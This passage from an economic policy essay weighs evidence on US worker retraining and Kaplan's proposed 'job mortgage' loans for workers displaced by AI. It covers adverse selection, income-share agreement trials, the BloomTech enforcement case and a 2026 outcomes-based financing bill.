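Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are much gloomier. They examined 23 million periods of WIOA program participation. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27% of participants stayed in the same occupation and 45% returned to the same industry. Few moved to work that was less exposed to automation. When participants did better afterwards, it was usually because their pay had risen, and some of that rise would have happened anyway.

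Both studies can be right, because they examine different questions in different groups. Hyman and colleagues study trainees, only a small share of whom stayed in the same detailed occupation. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data received any training, so their figures mostly describe people who got job-search help and often returned to familiar work.

Jacobs and Canedy's main results also compare each participant's pay before and after the program. Suppose a clerk who normally earns $10,000 a quarter enrolls after her employer cuts her hours and her pay falls to $7,000. If her pay later returns to $10,000, a before-and-after comparison shows a $3,000 gain even if the program did nothing. Hyman and colleagues would compare her with a similar clerk whose pay had also recovered, and find no gain.

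The two studies also measure automation differently. Jacobs and Canedy use routine task intensity, a score for how much of a job consists of repetitive, rule-bound work. This score suits the computers and robots of 2017–2023 better than generative AI. A worker who leaves a repetitive warehouse job to write marketing copy does less routine work but is more exposed to AI, so the two studies could score the same move in opposite ways.

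The type of training also matters. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71% of people in registered apprenticeships had a better outcome on a combined score for pay and routine work, compared with 58% of people who got no training. The share was also 71% for people in customized training, which has close ties to employers too. It was 73% for people in job-readiness courses, but that figure is based on fewer than 60 usable records. The apprentices gained in pay, but on average their work became no less routine. They may also have been stronger candidates from the start.

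Older participants were less likely to improve their position: about 59% of those in their late thirties did so, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64. The most common occupation after training was heavy truck driving, which 16% of trainees entered. In 2015, Kaplan predicted that robots would take over driving, so some of these drivers may have to retrain again.

Neither study covers a large AI shock. Hyman's data end in 2024 and Jacobs and Canedy's in 2023. In the August 2025 version of Hyman's paper, the gains came mostly from years when employers were desperate for workers. If AI put many people out of work at once, trainees would compete with each other for fewer vacancies. But an earlier review of more than 200 programs suggested that they work better in weak labor markets, so it is unclear whether training would become more or less effective. Jacobs and Canedy also point to older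 randomized trials of federal training that found no significant gain in employment or earnings, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the $2,900.

Even if the training works, little of it is available. WIOA's two main adult programs spend $500 million a year on about 200,000 training vouchers, which people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI already use. If unemployment rose to 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, they would need about 50 years at that rate to train each of the additional 10 million unemployed people once.

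## Would lenders, employers and workers use job mortgages?

Public money for training is so scarce that private loans could do a lot of good. But no lender appears to have offered a job mortgage on Kaplan's terms in the eleven years since he proposed it. Lenders and schools have tried several similar contracts, and we can guess from their results which parts of his design would cause trouble.

The job mortgage is closer to an outcomes-based loan than to an income-share agreement. Under an outcomes-based loan, a student owes a fixed balance, but the lender reduces or suspends her repayments when she earns little. Under an income-share agreement, she owes no fixed sum and instead pays a fixed percentage of her later income for a set period in return for training.

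| | Job mortgage | Income-share agreement | Outcomes-based loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the worker owes | The loan plus interest | A share of income, usually up to a cap | A fixed balance, often without interest |
| When she pays nothing | While she is out of work | While she earns less than a threshold | While she earns less than a threshold |
| When it ends | When she has repaid (Kaplan gives no other date) | After a set period, or at the cap | When she has repaid, or usually after a time limit |
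| What the employer does | Signs a non-binding letter of intent | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, but sometimes repays for her |

Holzer and Socolow (2026) reviewed 33 US programs of these two kinds in *Lessons Learned*. Workers usually pay nothing until they earn $40,000 to $50,000 a year, and then typically pay 10% to 15% of their income above that threshold, for at most two to six years. A claims clerk who retrained and then earned $30,000 a year would pay nothing on those terms, but she would pay $3,000 a year on a job mortgage with a 10% limit.

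Nonprofits run all 13 of the outcomes-based loans in the review, and most of the loans charge no interest. The loans are therefore poor evidence that for-profit lenders would offer job mortgages, as Kaplan's proposal requires.

### Why private investors stay away

Friedman suspected that nobody was buying shares in students' future earnings because of collection costs. Herbst and Hendren (2024), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, blame adverse selection. People know their own prospects better than the provider of a contract does, so the contract tends to attract those on whom the provider loses money.

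Suppose four students have the same grades and are starting the same course, so an investor can't tell them apart. The investor wants to buy a tenth of each student's income for ten years. The students privately expect that share to be worth $6,000, $10,000, $14,000 and $18,000. The investor offers each of them the average, $12,000.

The students dislike risk, and each would accept 10% less than her share is worth to have the money for certain. The two with the best prospects still refuse the $12,000 offer, because they want at least $12,600 and $16,200. The investor is left with two shares worth $8,000 on average and loses an average of $4,000 on each. If the investor cuts the offer to $8,000, the $10,000 student refuses too, because she wants at least $9,000. In a large group there is nearly always someone with slightly worse prospects, so each cut drives away the students with the best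 prospects among those who remain, until hardly anyone is left.

Whether this happens depends on how much students know about their own futures and how much they would pay for protection. Herbst and Hendren used a survey that asked more than 20,000 first-year college students in 2012 about their expected salary, expected occupation and chances of graduating, then followed up five years later. The students' expectations helped predict their outcomes, even among students who looked alike on paper. In the 2021 working paper, Herbst and Hendren estimate that students already know roughly half of the variation in their later incomes when they enroll.

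For an investor to break even, the typical student would have to accept 61 cents for every dollar of future income she signed away, measured in present value (what future payments are worth today). Herbst and Hendren estimate that no student would accept such terms, so the private market fails. They inferred this from a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, not from observed refusals, but the result holds when they assume students are considerably more cautious.

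Their figures for loans are closer to Kaplan's proposal. A typical student would have to repay $1.19 per dollar on a loan that the lender forgives if she finds no job, and $1.87 on a loan that she can wholly or partly avoid repaying if she falls behind. The job mortgage resembles both, but its payments resume when the borrower finds work. This costs the lender less than forgiveness would, so $1.87 is probably too high for it.

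These estimates are for people starting college, and estimates for displaced workers could be higher or lower. A lender can look at the claims clerk's 20-year pay record, so it knows more about her than about an 18-year-old. But she may also know something the lender doesn't, such as that her back is too weak for nursing.

Herbst and Hendren think the government should subsidize the contracts that private investors can't profitably sell. They divide the benefit to students by the net cost to the government, including any change in tax revenue. Subsidized shares of income yield $1.86 of benefit per dollar, compared with $1.17 for grants to students in general, because successful graduates pay more back. Loans forgiven if the student finds no job yield $1.42, but loans that students can get out of when they fall behind on payments yield only $0.79. These results make a stronger case for subsidizing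 Friedman's contract than Kaplan's. The argument for subsidies also casts doubt on Kaplan's hope that private lenders could provide the loans.

A letter of intent would solve only part of the problem. The lender would learn about the demand for nurses, but adverse selection comes from what the borrower knows about herself. If the hospital signs the same letter for everyone who asks, the lender still can't tell which students expect to quit.

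The letter would be much more useful to the lender if the hospital interviewed and tested people before signing, because the lender would then learn about the borrower from an employer that is good at judging nurses. But people who failed the interview would find it even harder to borrow. Holzer and Socolow report that the best training programs with close ties to employers already screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, and so exclude the workers who most need help.

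### What happened when the payments came due

The best-documented trial is the Career Impact Bond, an income-share agreement that the nonprofit Social Finance launched in 2019 with a $50 million fund. It paid for courses in information technology, software, diesel repair and clinical research, which normally lasted 5 to 23 weeks and cost between $8,750 and $35,000. Azurdia, Kazis and colleagues (2024) studied it for the research organization MDRC in *Income Share Agreements to Finance Short-Term Career Training*. In their survey of new students, 79% said they would have found it difficult to pay for the course otherwise.

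In a typical contract, the student paid 9% of her entire income once she earned $45,000, for up to six years or until she had paid 1.3 times the tuition. A raise from $44,900 to $45,100 would therefore have cost her about $4,060 a year, giving her a strong reason to avoid or hide it.

Repayment went badly. Azurdia and colleagues looked at 702 people with ordinary agreements whose courses had ended at least a year earlier. Only 48% had ever made a payment, and 38% were in compliance, including those whose payments were on hold because they earned too little. About half were not reporting their income at all. Compliance was 55% among people with at least an associate's degree and 32% among those who had not gone beyond high school.

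Some of this was bad administration. The companies collecting the money changed during the study, and more than a third of the students surveyed didn't find the terms easy to understand. A commercial lender could probably collect more by pursuing people harder, but that would make the contract less appealing to workers.

MDRC's final report, in 2025, was no more encouraging about repayment. According to Holzer and Socolow, 37% of those who owed payments were up to date. Most students finished their courses, and a strong majority said the training had helped them get better jobs, but only about 40% thought it was worth what they had paid in time and money. The study had no comparison group, and only about a quarter of the students answered the follow-up surveys on earnings, so nobody knows how much the training raised their pay. (Holzer and Socolow wrote for the research arm of Social Finance,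 which runs more than a third of the programs they reviewed, so their frankness about the failures is to their credit.)

One version of the Career Impact Bond is the closest thing to a job mortgage that anyone has tried. Some diesel students were guaranteed a job with an employer, who made their payments for as long as they worked there. Of 155 such students, 97% had made at least one payment and 72% were up to date. Most of those who had stopped paying had left the employer. This is good evidence for involving employers, but these employers guaranteed jobs and made the payments, and Kaplan's letter of intent doesn't commit an employer to do either.

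College students have also used income-share agreements, most prominently at Purdue University. Two-thirds of the participants paid less than they would have on a comparable fixed loan, according to *New Legislation Would Expand Student Access to Affordable Education Financing* (Pollack, 2026). Pollack, of the nonprofit Jobs for the Future, counts this as a success, which it was for the students, but an investor might take it as a warning. Earlier research found that Purdue's participants were more likely to choose lower-paying fields and jobs. Herbst and Hendren think this could be adverse selection, but students may also have felt free to take those jobs because the agreements protected them.

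The most notorious failure is BloomTech, a coding school formerly called Lambda School. It signed more than 11,000 income-share agreements between 2017 and 2023, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2024). A graduate who earned more than $50,000 in a related job paid 17% of her income until she had made 24 monthly payments or paid $30,000. On $50,000 a year she would pay $17,000 in total, and on $90,000 she would reach the $30,000 cap. If she missed a single payment, she owed the whole $30,000 at once.

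BloomTech told students that the agreements were risk-free and were not loans. It advertised that at least 71% of its students found jobs, and at one time 86%, but told investors the figure was closer to 50%. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, boasted of placing 100% of one group in jobs, but that group had only one student. The CFPB permanently banned the company from consumer lending, barred Allred from student lending for ten years and canceled some students' remaining payments. BloomTech and Allred neither admitted nor denied the findings.

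The BloomTech case matters for Kaplan's proposal mainly because of who carried the risk. BloomTech said it made money only when its students did, but it sold many of the agreements to investors soon after students signed, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each. Investors who pay that for a contract worth up to $30,000 presumably expect many graduates to pay little. Kaplan separates the lender from the school, which removes one conflict of interest. But a lender that could sell its job mortgages the next day would still have little reason to check whether the letters behind them were any good.

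### What would make an employer's letter worth something?

Under Kaplan's proposal, the hospital would get a break on payroll taxes if it hires the clerk. He doesn't give an amount, but US employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, so a full exemption on a $50,000 salary would save the hospital $3,825 a year. That could easily decide which of two similar applicants it hires.

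The tax break wouldn't make the letters more reliable. If only people with letters qualified for it, the hospital would have even more reason to sign letters for everyone it might conceivably want to hire. Lenders could respond by checking how many of an employer's past letters had led to jobs. This would work quite well for a hospital that hires nurses every year, but not for a small firm that hires one technician every five years.

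Trained workers can also leave, which Holzer and Socolow say is why employers hesitate to pay for skills that competitors could use. Under a job mortgage, the hospital doesn't risk tuition money, but it could still waste the time it spends interviewing applicants and helping a school design its course. The less confident it is of getting the nurse, the less of that work it will do.

Programs that do get money from employers usually tie the worker to the employer in some way. Under South Carolina's BOLD Career Pathways, employers repay a student's loan in exchange for a commitment to work for them for a set number of years. FinWise Bank has lent about $2.2 million in a pilot in which the employer repays the loan over a period of employment. This suggests that private lenders will finance training when a company is paying, though the bank is then relying more on the company's credit than on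 the student's future earnings.

The worker gives up some freedom under this arrangement. The diesel mechanics had to take over the remaining payments if they left their first employer, and some told Azurdia and colleagues that this might keep them in a job when they could earn more elsewhere. Economic theory also suggests that an employer who repays the loan will recover some of the cost by offering lower wages. Kaplan's borrower stays free to change jobs because the letter is only a weak commitment, but that also makes it less useful to a lender.

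The evidence for involving employers in the training itself is better, and it doesn't come only from apprenticeships. WorkAdvance trained low-income people for industries such as health care and manufacturing. In a randomized trial, MDRC found significant earnings gains at three of the program's four sites by the second year, with an average gain of 14%, or nearly $2,000 (*New Findings Show That WorkAdvance Sectoral Training and Advancement Program Boosts Earnings*, 2016). This supports Kaplan's idea that schools should teach what employers ask for, but it doesn't show whether the graduates would have repaid a loan.

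### What if the skill expires before the loan?

If skills go out of date as fast as Kaplan expects, lenders may also find that a loan outlasts the skill that secures it, whereas a house usually outlasts a 30-year mortgage. The clerk in the earlier example still owed $7,900 when her job disappeared. This difficulty is an inference from Kaplan's argument, and no trial has shown it.

The losses would also come at the same time. A lender with thousands of borrowers can usually cover defaults by charging everyone slightly more, because people lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. But if AI became able to do medical billing, most of the people who had borrowed to learn it might stop paying in the same year. Interviewing them beforehand wouldn't have helped the lender, because they didn't know this would happen either.

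Holzer and Socolow notice a similar problem with existing programs. Workers whose new skills become obsolete don't have to repay while their earnings are low, so investors get less than expected and nonprofit funds have less to lend to the next students. A limit on repayments changes who bears the loss but doesn't reduce it, and a private lender who expected such losses would charge more or refuse to lend.

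Shorter courses would help. The clerk would pay off a $10,000 loan, about what the diesel course cost, in the third year instead of the fifth on the terms of the earlier example (6% interest, and 10% of a $50,000 salary). The employer's letter would also be more reliable, since a hospital can predict its needs ten weeks ahead more easily than two years ahead. But nobody can train as a registered nurse in ten weeks, and if Autor and Thompson are right about expertise, a job that many people can learn quickly is less likely to pay well.

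A more promising answer is public insurance against the collapse of a whole occupation. The government could cover part of a lender's losses if official statistics showed a sharp fall in employment or pay among, say, medical billers. Borrowers would know little more than anyone else about the chances of such a collapse, so the insurance shouldn't attract only bad risks. Lenders would have to absorb some of the loss, or they would keep financing courses for jobs that were plainly disappearing. Taxpayers would again bear much of the risk, but private lenders are badly placed to take it on.

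### The bill before Congress

A bipartisan bill would give outcomes-based loans and income-share agreements their own federal rules. Senator Todd Young introduced the Outcomes-Based Financing for Students Act on June 24, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *New student financial tools offered under bipartisan, bicameral bill from Young, Houchin*. The U.S. House's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act* (2026) followed a day later and went to four committees. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

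Under the U.S. Senate's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act*, a worker would pay nothing while she earned less than 250% of the federal poverty line for a single person, a threshold Pollack puts at $39,900 in 2026. A provider couldn't offer her a contract that, together with any similar ones she already had, would take more than 20% of her income. If she stayed below 350% of the poverty line ($55,860), the effective interest rate couldn't exceed 8% plus the rate on ten-year government bonds, or about 12% now. The obligation would end after at most 240 monthly payments or 30 years, and she could discharge it in bankruptcy like an ordinary loan.

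Several clauses address problems from earlier programs. A lender could demand the whole balance only after 180 days of missed payments, and could never do so under an income-share agreement. Providers would have to show what a student would pay at a range of incomes. Workers could let the tax authority share their income records with the provider, which would reduce the collection costs that worried Friedman. An employer's payments toward a worker's contract would count as tax-free educational assistance, a smaller incentive for employers than Kaplan's payroll tax break.

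To qualify, a job mortgage would have to add an income threshold and an end date, and the lender couldn't take a legal claim on the clerk's wages as security. She could agree to payroll deductions but could also cancel them. The lender would rely on her promise to pay part of her income, with no collateral in the usual sense.

Pollack argues that the bill would help students when they need it, because new limits on federal loans took effect in July 2026 and about 10% of students will face a funding gap. The bill would also make clear that providers may set terms based on a program's results, such as its graduation rate or its graduates' earnings. Kaplan wanted something very similar when he complained that the government lends as readily for law as for nursing. But some colleges have poor results because they admit disadvantaged students, who might then have to pay more.

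The endorsements published by the office of Rep. Erin Houchin, the bill's House sponsor, include several from organizations that offer this kind of finance and so have an interest in the bill. Borrower advocates have been hostile to the industry. Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Halts Silicon Valley Predatory Student Lending Scheme* (2024), written before the bill, calls Allred an "Income Share Agreement" loan shark. Such critics could object that the bill overrides state laws requiring lenders to check whether a borrower can afford to repay. They could also object that the 20% limit ignores ordinary student loans, so a worker's total payments could be considerably higher.

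The bill would make these contracts safer for workers than BloomTech's were, and the tax records might persuade some lenders to try them. But the bill does little about adverse selection. Letting workers escape the debt in bankruptcy would address Kaplan's complaint about lifelong liability, but Herbst and Hendren estimated the highest price, $1.87 per dollar, for loans that borrowers could escape. Young says the bill would help students "without burdening taxpayers", but if Herbst and Hendren are right, a private market of any size would need taxpayer support.
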